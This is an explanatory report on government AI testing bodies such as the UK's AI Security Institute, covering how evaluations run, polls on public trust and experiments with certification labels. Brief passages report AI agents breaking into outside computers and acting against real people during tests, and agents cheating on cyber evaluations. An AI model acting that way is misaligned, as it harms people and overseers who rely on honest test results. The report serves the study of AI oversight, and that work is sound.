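# Government AI safety testing bodies: their effect on public trust, adoption and national AI development

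## What government AI testing bodies do and why their effects are disputed

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for risks, whether or not it has legal powers. The United Kingdom launched the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025; the abbreviation AISI covers both names. The United States announced its own, inside the Commerce Department, within weeks of the British launch, and about ten governments now have such a body. Many of these governments also use money or diplomacy to get advanced AI built at home. People disagree about how the two activities affect each other. Testing might help the domestic industry by making the public more willing to use AI, or it might slow the industry down. Governments might also shape the testing to suit the industry.

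Testing bodies mostly look at frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A single general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry problem or work as an agent, using tools such as a web browser to carry out a long task by itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out in *Safety first?* (2024) that there is no agreed way to measure where the frontier lies. AISI has used the computing power that went into training a model as a rough guide, and admits that this could miss dangerous systems. In the United States the line is partly secret, because under *Executive Order 14409* (2026) the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability.

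Developers train a frontier model on a very large amount of data and then have to test it to find out what it can do, because they do not choose its abilities one by one. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported an early evaluation in which accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% across a series of models from 2021 to 2023. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a model's release, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back.

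### One test, from access to publication

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives a detailed account of how a government test runs.

Government testing starts with the developer's consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. Governments and companies formalise this cooperation in agreements. By December 2025 the UK government had memoranda of understanding with the developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and according to AISI all of them include a commitment to work with it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Congressional Research Service, describes similar American agreements. These gave the Commerce Department's standards agency,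 NIST, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not cover every frontier company. Such arrangements can lapse quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI got its access back after 17 days.

Government testers ask developers for more than access to the finished product. AISI requests a "helpful only" version of the model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined attacker would uncover. It also asks to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk to the company's evaluation staff, and it seeks a guarantee that the company will not log the test questions. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that AISI could usually only send prompts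 to a model and could not see the training data. According to press reports, three of the four major developers had failed to provide early access to their latest models. Access has since deepened, and by July 2026 AISI was running hacking tests with the developers' misuse filters off, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Testers depend less on developers' consent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but without an agreement they have to wait for the release.

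Next the testers choose which risks to test for. AISI's 2024 agenda covered misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological harm, the strength of safeguards, effects on individuals and society, and loss of control. For loss of control, testers ask whether a model could copy itself across the internet, deceive people or build more capable models than itself. For each risk, they try to work backwards from a particular route to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. Governments have an advantage here because they hold secret information about who might attack and how. But the choice of risks is also political. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework the White House completed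 in August 2026 deals with hacking ability. A model could do well under that framework and still be dangerous in some other way.

Then come the test runs. Time is short, so AISI writes and reviews its questions, its scoring rules and even a draft of the report before the model arrives. Its 2024 plan had three levels of effort:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Models answer large sets of questions, and another AI model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Agents attempt "capture the flag" exercises, in which they have to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of data.
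- If the automated results show a worrying jump, staff spend a further one to two weeks probing by hand. They look for better ways to draw out the model's abilities and invent new attacks on its safeguards.
- For the most serious findings, specialists spend several weeks trying to get harmful help from the model. The testers may also run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

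A poor score shows only what testers could get a model to do in the time they had, and testers with more time might get it to do more. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that agents' measured ability changed when it let them use more computing power, and that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Laboratory results also may not hold for the version of a model that the public uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features.

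The report goes to the developer, ideally before release. AISI offers no warranty on its findings and says it is not responsible for what the company does with them. This step still has some practical effect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, though that figure does not show how many the companies fixed.

The last step is publication, though AISI promises to publish only "a select portion" of its results. It has put out joint reports with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both in late 2024, and on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). When no result is published, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested, and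 an unpublished result can hardly give the public a reason for trust. AISI also keeps its methods confidential to prevent gaming, with good reason, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. Taylor (2026), who set up the US centre in an earlier form, nonetheless argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for checking models against safety benchmarks that are public and that people can interpret.

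### How a testing body differs from a regulator, a certifier and a private evaluator

A regulator can compel companies to act and punish those that don't. Drug regulators, the usual comparison, require a company to show that a medicine is safe and works, to standards they set, and can keep the medicine off the market. AISI has no such powers over AI models, and it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception among the bodies that test models, because it also enforces the EU's AI law.

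The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks testing means little unless the tester can block a release. That seems too strong. Companies have their own reasons to fix a weakness once someone shows it to them, and a government that learns early what a new model can do can prepare its hospitals and networks, whatever the developer decides. The objection is strongest when a fix is expensive or the launch date is close, because the company's interests then differ from the public's and the tester has no leverage.

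A certifier declares that a product meets a set standard, often with a label or seal. AISI has never certified a model as safe. It says that designating a system "safe" is not the goal of its evaluations, and in 2024 it judged that the science was not mature enough for certification. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* says that procurement teams may at first have taken AISI's existence as reassurance, although each organisation still has to check that the AI service it buys behaves as intended.

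Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar technical work. They do not have access to the state's secret intelligence, but they also do not answer to politicians. The two kinds of organisation often work together. AISI used work by METR and Apollo Research in its demonstrations at the 2023 summit, and in 2026 it asked METR for an outside review of an accident in one of its tests.

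### From safety to security

The British body grew out of a government taskforce that dates from April 2023. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as an institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its mission as "to minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Japan launched its own institute in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies together as technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Their work consisted of research, standards and cooperation, all centred on evaluations. Critics were already saying that the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies, that they neglected competitiveness or fairness, and that closeness to industry might compromise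 their impartiality. Araujo and colleagues also guessed that France might start a second wave with more interest in innovation.

The British and US testing bodies and their international network have all dropped "safety" from their names. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". That month Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. The network that the institutes formed in 2024 is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation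 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

In the summer of 2026, testing itself became news. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking exercises had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The White House finished its voluntary testing framework within days of the first company disclosures.

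### Two claims, and two kinds of conflict

A national model programme is a government's effort to have advanced models built at home. Such programmes take three forms, which governments often combine. The state may pay for a model directly, for instance through a public laboratory or a group of universities. It may support domestic companies with grants, cheap computing power or government contracts. Or it may promote its companies' models abroad, so that other countries build on them instead of a rival's.

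Supporters of testing say that it helps a national AI programme by increasing trust and adoption. They argue that people and firms hold back from AI partly because they cannot check it themselves, and that an independent tester can check it for them, giving them grounds to trust AI and so use it. AISI holds that "trust in AI and adoption both hinge on a shared understanding" of how AI systems behave. The supporters' argument requires every step from testing to trust to adoption to hold, and any of them could fail independently.

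Opponents claim that a government cannot both help its AI developers advance and test their models properly. This claim covers two distinct complaints.

One worry is that testing gets in the way of development. It takes up time and engineers, and it may delay a launch while a foreign competitor goes ahead. This worry has already shaped policy. Trump withdrew an earlier version of the June 2026 executive order amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The version he signed gives the government 30 days of access before deployment, but only if the developer agrees.

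The other complaint is capture, meaning that the state's interest in development corrupts the testing. Officials who want a national company to succeed might steer testers away from its weak points, withhold a bad result, or publish only results that embarrass a foreign rival. ABC News said in November 2026 that staff at the US centre were reporting to the White House and that this had raised concerns about their independence. Such a reporting line gives politicians an opportunity to interfere, but it doesn't show that they have changed a finding.

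Obstruction and capture call for opposite remedies. People who fear obstruction will want testers to be quick, narrow in scope and easy to refuse, while those who fear capture will want them to have legal powers and some distance from ministers. A body that cannot delay a launch is unlikely to obstruct developers, though it may be easy to capture. Testing could delay developers by a few weeks and still benefit them overall if it brought in enough new users, so the obstruction and trust claims can both be true. Capture would reduce a tester's trustworthiness, meaning the qualities that would justify trust, but the public may not notice, so a captured tester could raise trust and adoption as much as an honest one, at least until something went wrong.

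## The argument that testing builds trust, and what opinion surveys show

The argument that government testing helps AI spread has four premises:

1. People doubt that AI is safe and want someone to check it.
2. Independent tests produce information that bears on those doubts.
3. People learn of the results and believe them.
4. People who come to trust AI more also use it more.

Trust here means willingness to rely on an AI system, or on an institution, without being able to check it oneself. Almost no chatbot users can find out whether their chatbot would help a stranger build a weapon, so almost all of them rely on trust of some kind. Opinion polls can test the first premise fairly directly and provide some evidence on the second and third. The fourth is about behaviour and mostly needs other evidence.

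People who want different policies make this argument. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has said that for many business leaders "ethical concerns remain a major barrier to adoption". Parker (2025), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, used the remark in *Great (public) expectations* to criticise the government's policy, and thinks that making AI "safe before sale" would win public confidence faster than light regulation does. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks about AI* aims to speed up adoption, and it also concludes that public trust needs to be built. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of that study, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, links good governance to the trust that the government's growth plans need.

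Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) makes this argument for the United States. It proposes a voluntary testing body that would inform companies and the public, and it warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market will "scare away" customers. It cites facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017 the US standards agency NIST has tested algorithms that developers choose to submit, and has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the ranking to compare products. This is a good precedent for voluntary testing, but facial recognition is easier to test than a frontier model because an algorithm either identifies the right person or doesn't. A frontier model can do thousands of things, and no single score covers them.

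In September 2026 Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The agreement took the place of new federal rules, so the companies had a reason to sign it even if they didn't expect it to increase public trust.

These supporters disagree about what would produce trust. Parker wants binding law backed by a regulator, while Brookings thinks a voluntary tester is enough. Evidence that people would feel better about AI under strict laws supports Parker's proposal but may not support Brookings'.

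### Trust that matches the facts

People can be harmed by trusting an untrustworthy model, or miss out on benefits by distrusting a trustworthy one. The sensible aim is for people's trust in a model to match how trustworthy it is. But a government that wants more adoption has much more reason to worry about people who trust AI too little than to look for people who trust it too much.

Some people probably trust AI more than they should. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, in which using AI appeared to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The researchers recruited respondents online without random sampling, and the survey can't easily rule out that confident people were keener to use AI in the first place. Still, if using AI does give people unearned confidence,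 a good testing body will sometimes have to lower their trust.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the security firm Enkrypt AI found that R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce harmful material and malicious code. Brookings calls the finding a public service, because businesses then knew to take extra care before building R1 into their systems. Some presumably decided not to use it, which was a good result given what Enkrypt AI found.

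Government testers have also published unwelcome findings. In 2024 the US centre tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards with methods that were already public. Readers should have trusted the safeguards less after this, but they might reasonably have trusted the testers more, since people have no reason to believe a body that reports only good news. Trust in a model and trust in its tester can therefore move in opposite directions, and a poll question about "trust in AI" will not separate them.

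### What a test result should do to a person's belief

Suppose a person thinks a new model is 80% likely to be safe, meaning, for example, that its safeguards would stop an amateur from getting help with a biological weapon. A testing body then announces that the model passed its test. How much more confident should the person be?

How likely a model that passes is to be safe depends on how often unsafe models pass. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 200 are not. If a lenient test passes 95% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones, 760 safe models and 120 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has about an 86% chance of being safe (760/880). If a stricter test still passes 95% of the safe models but only 10% of the unsafe ones, 760 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, and that chance rises to about 97%.

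| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 86% | 33% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 97% | 18% |

Expressed as odds, the person's starting belief is 4 to 1 in favour of safety. A pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate of safe models divided by the pass rate of unsafe ones, which is about 1.6 for the lenient test and 9.5 for the strict one. A tester can therefore reassure people only to the extent that it would have failed an unsafe model.

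If the testing body doesn't publish the result, a person who infers nothing from that will still believe the model is 80% likely to be safe. But suppose the person knows that the body tests half of all models and publishes only the passes. Under the strict test, 390 of the 1,000 models would get a published pass. The other 610 would include 190 of the 200 unsafe ones, so a model with no published result would be only about 69% likely to be safe. AISI publishes only some of its results and the US centre has stopped publishing, so well-informed observers might become warier of a model because it has no published result.

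Under the strict test, 78% of models pass and belief in them rises to 97%, while 22% fail and belief in them drops to 18%. The average across all 1,000 models is still exactly 80%. So for people whose starting beliefs are accurate, information from tests raises trust in some models and lowers it in others, but can't raise it on average.

Testing can still raise adoption, because people use a model only if they are confident enough that it is safe. A cautious person who requires at least a 90% likelihood of safety would use none of the 1,000 models without testing. With the strict test, this person would use 780 of them, but with the lenient test they would still use none, because 86% is below their threshold. A more relaxed person who requires only 70% would use all 1,000 without any test. The strict test would make this person drop 220 models, 180 of which were unsafe. The effect of testing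 on total adoption therefore depends on how many people of each kind there are.

Testing could still raise average trust in two ways. If the public is too pessimistic at the start, accurate results will on the whole be better than people expected. Developers may also fix the faults that testers find, so that a larger share of models is safe. The second seems the better argument for testing, since fixing faults makes AI more trustworthy whether or not the public is paying attention.

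If the tester in this example were captured, and officials turned half of the strict test's failures into passes, a model that passed would be about 88% likely to be safe. People who thought the tester was honest would still believe the figure was 97%. Adoption would rise, but the extra trust would be mistaken.

In reality, safety is a matter of degree, AISI doesn't issue passes, and nobody outside a testing body knows what share of unsafe models its tests would catch. The public has to guess that share, which in practice means deciding how much to trust the tester.

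### Whether people doubt AI and want it checked

The argument that testing builds trust assumes that the public is cautious about AI, and polls in Britain and the United States show that it is. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and criticised researchers for mixing up attitudes (whether people think well of AI), acceptance (whether they are willing to use it) and trust. They also warned against confusing what researchers hope for with what they find. Most of the polls below measure attitudes and policy preferences rather than trust in the sense used here. They don't necessarily show whether people will use AI, since a person can want AI development to slow down and still use a chatbot every day.

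The Ada Lovelace Institute asked the most detailed British questions, in a poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker reports that 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if that meant delays. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, so the first figure may be somewhat inflated. But most people didn't agree with the second statement, despite the same bias, which suggests that the preference for safety is real.

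The poll's best-known result, also 89%, has been reported in two ways. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* described it as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". Parker reported that 89% said it was important that regulation of AI be independent, and just 1% said it was "not at all" important. Parker's version describes a weaker commitment, because people can think independence is important without backing a regulator with particular powers. But the institute also asked about powers, and support was almost as high. It found that 85% wanted government or regulators to be able to remove harmful tools from public access, 89% wanted them to be able to halt the use of tools that cause harm, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

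Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults in the United States from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, while 9% did not. When respondents chose among four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which is a much stronger measure than today's voluntary pre-deployment testing. Another 47% wanted companies to slow down.

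AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults in the same week. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

These polls came soon after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, but earlier polls suggest that people already had similar doubts. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, months before the first disclosures. Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a jump. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since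 March. These doubts seem settled, and a few reassuring test reports may not shift them much.

Other American polls point the same way:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade.
- Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.
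- Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults.

Campaign groups have paid for some of the polling, and their questions can lead the respondent. In Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, 63% said that AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, after the question gave nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. University pollsters and news organisations also get large majorities with plainer wording, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the campaign groups' polls.

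A more serious weakness is that respondents could express support without giving anything up. Quinnipiac did mention slower development, but it didn't mention any drawback for the respondent personally, such as waiting longer for a useful product. In the same poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal points out that it is unclear how people would rank that against safety. The polls show that most people want AI checked and don't mind some delay in the abstract, but it is unknown how much delay they would accept.

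The premise may also hold less well outside the West. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. The worked example suggests that in a country where most people are already content to use AI, testing would mainly put people off the models that fail. Researchers also know less about such countries. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% covered the United States and under 6% covered India.

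### Support for a regulator and support for a voluntary tester

Most of these questions are about mandatory rules, which AISI and the US centre don't impose. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about mandatory testing, and Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet standards. *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports on a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse material. Four in five people in that poll wanted regulation for safe design and compulsory testing for harms before release. AISI can't compel anyone, so it would be a mistake to count these majorities as support for it.

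Two polls have named AISI. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), by the campaign group ControlAI working with the polling company YouGov, reports 74% support for turning AISI into a regulator. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* reports that 78% wanted AISI, "or similar", to have real powers to make AI systems safe, and that YouGov collected the data from 2,911 UK adults in December 2025. Both questions are about what people would like AISI to become. Someone who wants it to have powers may value the work it does already, or may think that a tester without powers is close to useless. The polls don't distinguish between these two views, although people who hold them would react quite differently to a favourable AISI report.

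An earlier British survey is more relevant here. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes asked more than 3,500 UK residents what would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 72% chose laws and regulations, up ten points from two years before. *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, from the research organisation NatCen, adds that 65% would be more comfortable if they could appeal to a human against an AI's decision, and 61% if they could get information on how AI makes decisions.

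More people said they would be reassured by law (72%) than by information (61%), but information still reassured a majority. Since a voluntary tester supplies information without legal force, this gives some support to the case for voluntary testing, with two reservations. First, learning how an AI system reached a decision about one's own benefits claim is different from reading a test result, such as that a model did badly at hacking. Second, people were predicting their own feelings, which they may not do well. Experiments that show people a label or seal and record their reactions avoid the second problem.

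In the same survey, over 75% thought that government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, should oversee AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. NatCen reports that a smaller majority, 58%, chose an independent regulator in particular.

Organisations often lack legal reassurance about using AI. Parker cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust in which a large majority of family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. Many police forces have held back from newer biometric technology because they lack a clear legal framework, and major insurers want to exclude AI risks from company policies. Doctors concerned about oversight probably want to know who is liable if an AI tool makes a mistake in a patient's notes, which even a good result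 in a frontier model test would not settle.

### Whether the tests bear on what people worry about

The second premise is weaker than the first. Some public worries do match what the testing bodies examine. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. These answers roughly correspond to misuse and loss of control, the two halves of AISI's work on dangerous capabilities. Concern about such risks is also widespread, with 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

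Many other worries are unrelated to dangerous capabilities. In the Diffusion.Au survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 70% said that creators must give permission and receive payment when companies train AI on their work, and 67% wanted tighter restrictions on children's use of AI. AP-NORC found that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A model could pass every hacking and biology test and still put people out of work. A very reliable model might even threaten more jobs, since employers could give it more work.

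People also worry more about particular uses of AI than about models in general. NatCen reports that concern about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% to 59% in two years. Facial recognition in policing worried 39% of the general population, but 52% of Asian and 57% of Black respondents. A laboratory test of the underlying model is little help in judging whether a benefits office treats claimants fairly, because that depends on how the office uses the software. AISI's remit also no longer includes bias, which most worries the groups with the least confidence in AI.

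Even if everyone read and believed a testing body's reports, the reports could resolve only some of the public's doubts about AI. Resolving those doubts matters because they include doubts about the gravest risks. But a report on bioweapons will do little to reassure an office worker who avoids AI because it might take their job.

### Whether people would believe a government tester

Polls are less encouraging for supporters of government testing when they measure trust in the government rather than trust in testing. In AP-NORC's September survey, 31% of Americans approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. 23% said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% said neither. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that the administration and Congress were not taking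 the risks seriously enough, yet wanted the government to write new rules. In Britain, 84% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, which makes the fear of regulatory capture nearly as common as the wish for oversight.

Trust in the companies is also low. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 51% of the British respondents did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. This distrust strengthens the case for an outside check on the companies, but distrust of government weakens the case for having the government provide it.

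Social scientists have found elsewhere that people who distrust their government may still want it to regulate. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study in which people with little trust in others were more likely to support regulation, even where they thought their government corrupt. A follow-up study with more data suggested that people favour government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust big companies. If that is right, the public only has to trust a testing body more than it trusts the developers whose models are tested.

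It is uncertain whether the public would trust a government testing body. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults through YouGov in June 2018 and found that 82% wanted AI and robots carefully managed. 41% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. The companies may have lost that lead since then. Company leaders did poorly in Quinnipiac's 2026 polling, though people tend to answer differently about leaders than about companies.

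Zhang and Dafoe's ranking also suggests that the kind of public body matters. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, each with the confidence of about half the respondents, followed by scientific organisations. Intelligence agencies did slightly worse, and the federal government was well below them. A testing body that people see as a group of scientists might therefore start with much more trust than one they see as part of the White House. The American move towards testing for national security reasons need not reduce trust either, if people associate it with the armed forces more than with politicians. That is a guess from old data, but a pollster could check it by describing the same tester in different ways to different respondents.

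People have to hear of a result before they can believe it. Support for giving AISI powers doesn't show that people knew of AISI before the pollster named it. Zhang and Dafoe had to describe the less familiar organisations to their respondents, and about one in five still answered "don't know" for bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN. A government testing body that publishes technical reports, or no reports at all, seems unlikely to be better known than CERN.

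Zhang and Dafoe cite studies in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more willing to accept genetically modified food. They expected a similar pattern for AI, but in their data, trust in organisations to develop AI responsibly did not predict support for developing it. Support for development is different from use, and opinions may have changed since 2018. More recently, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey with almost the same title as the September one, found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

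Testing may affect adoption even if the public does not know about testing bodies. A hospital's purchasing team can read a report and choose a safer product for patients who have never heard of AISI, but only if the team acts on the findings. The procurement teams that reportedly took comfort from AISI's mere existence did so without learning anything about the product they were buying.

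## Experiments on whether certification changes trust and intended use

Since 2023 several teams have run experiments on how people react to certificates for AI systems. The results are mostly evidence on whether people believe what testers report, which is the third premise of the argument for testing. They provide a little evidence on the second premise, that the reports address people's doubts. Most of the certificates were labels or seals for fictional products, and most participants only said what they would do.

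### Where labels raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults selected by a market research firm to match the census on age and sex. Each participant chose one high-stakes scenario, such as an AI that diagnoses illness or screens job applicants, and one low-stakes scenario, such as an AI that recommends music. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services, and asked participants to rate both systems again, supposing each had earned the label.

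With the label, trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49 to 58, and willingness to use them from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes systems, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. These gains were between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes AI less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

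The design is weak because everyone rated the systems twice and there was no control group. Participants who had just read about a label and then got the same questions again could easily tell which answer the researchers were hoping for, which may explain some of the rise.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) used a better design, with three experiments that randomly assigned who saw a label. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Those who saw a label for trustworthy AI, with a short explanation, scored 1.1 points higher on intention to use such systems, on a scale from 1 to 7. The team recruited this convenience sample through social media and direct messages. The participants' average age was 28, and most lived in Germany.

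The second experiment, with 232 people recruited in the same way, compared a simple label with one that also listed an EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The simple label raised intended use by 2.2 points and the detailed one by 2.5. These effects are suspiciously large for a small picture and a paragraph of text, perhaps because people who answer a researcher's direct message are keen to help.

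The third experiment had the best sample, 846 people whom the recruitment company Prolific selected to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised intended use by only 0.64 points, from 3.40 to 4.04, which moved the average participant from mild reluctance to about the middle of the scale (4), or indifference. This is probably the best available estimate of how a label affects the general public's intended use. The increase is about the same size, in standard deviations, as the gains in the Swiss survey.

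De Almeida and colleagues also measured cognitive trust, the judgement that the system is competent, and affective trust, the feeling that it is honest and means well. The label raised both in all three experiments. Once the team controlled for trust, the label had no further significant effect on intended use, as one would expect if labels work by raising trust. But people answered the questions about trust and use in the same sitting, and a generous mood would raise both scores, so the analysis can't establish that trust caused the intention to use the system.

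The labels in these studies could only be positive. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested one that could also be negative, a traffic light with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. Pfeuffer showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a light and some without. Trust and intended use rose from red to green, and participants would pay more for the better-rated of two products. Products with a red light were rated lower than products with no label. Opinions of the brand didn't change, although Pfeuffer notes that participants saw each pairing of brand and label only once.

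Every participant in that study saw all three colours, which made it obvious what Pfeuffer was varying. Pfeuffer also deliberately did not explain how a product would earn each colour, so people were reacting to the colour and a general list of criteria. The study is still useful because it shows that people will rate a product lower when it has an unfavourable label. A tester that publishes only good results gives up the ability to lower trust in poor products this way.

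### Where certification made no difference

In a preregistered online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*) found that AI seals generally did not affect trust. Wischnewski then worked on a second experiment, which asked people to decide what to do with a large sum of money.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. They randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers: an AI with no information about its quality; an AI with a certificate from TÜV, an inspection organisation that Germans know for checking cars; an AI with a mathematical proof that it followed its clients' preferences; or a human with a certificate.

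The proof is in principle much better evidence than an ordinary test. Testers can try only a limited number of cases, but formal verification proves that a stated property holds for every possible input. For example, it can prove that a client who dislikes risk will always get a low-risk portfolio.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
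| AI with TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human with certificate | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

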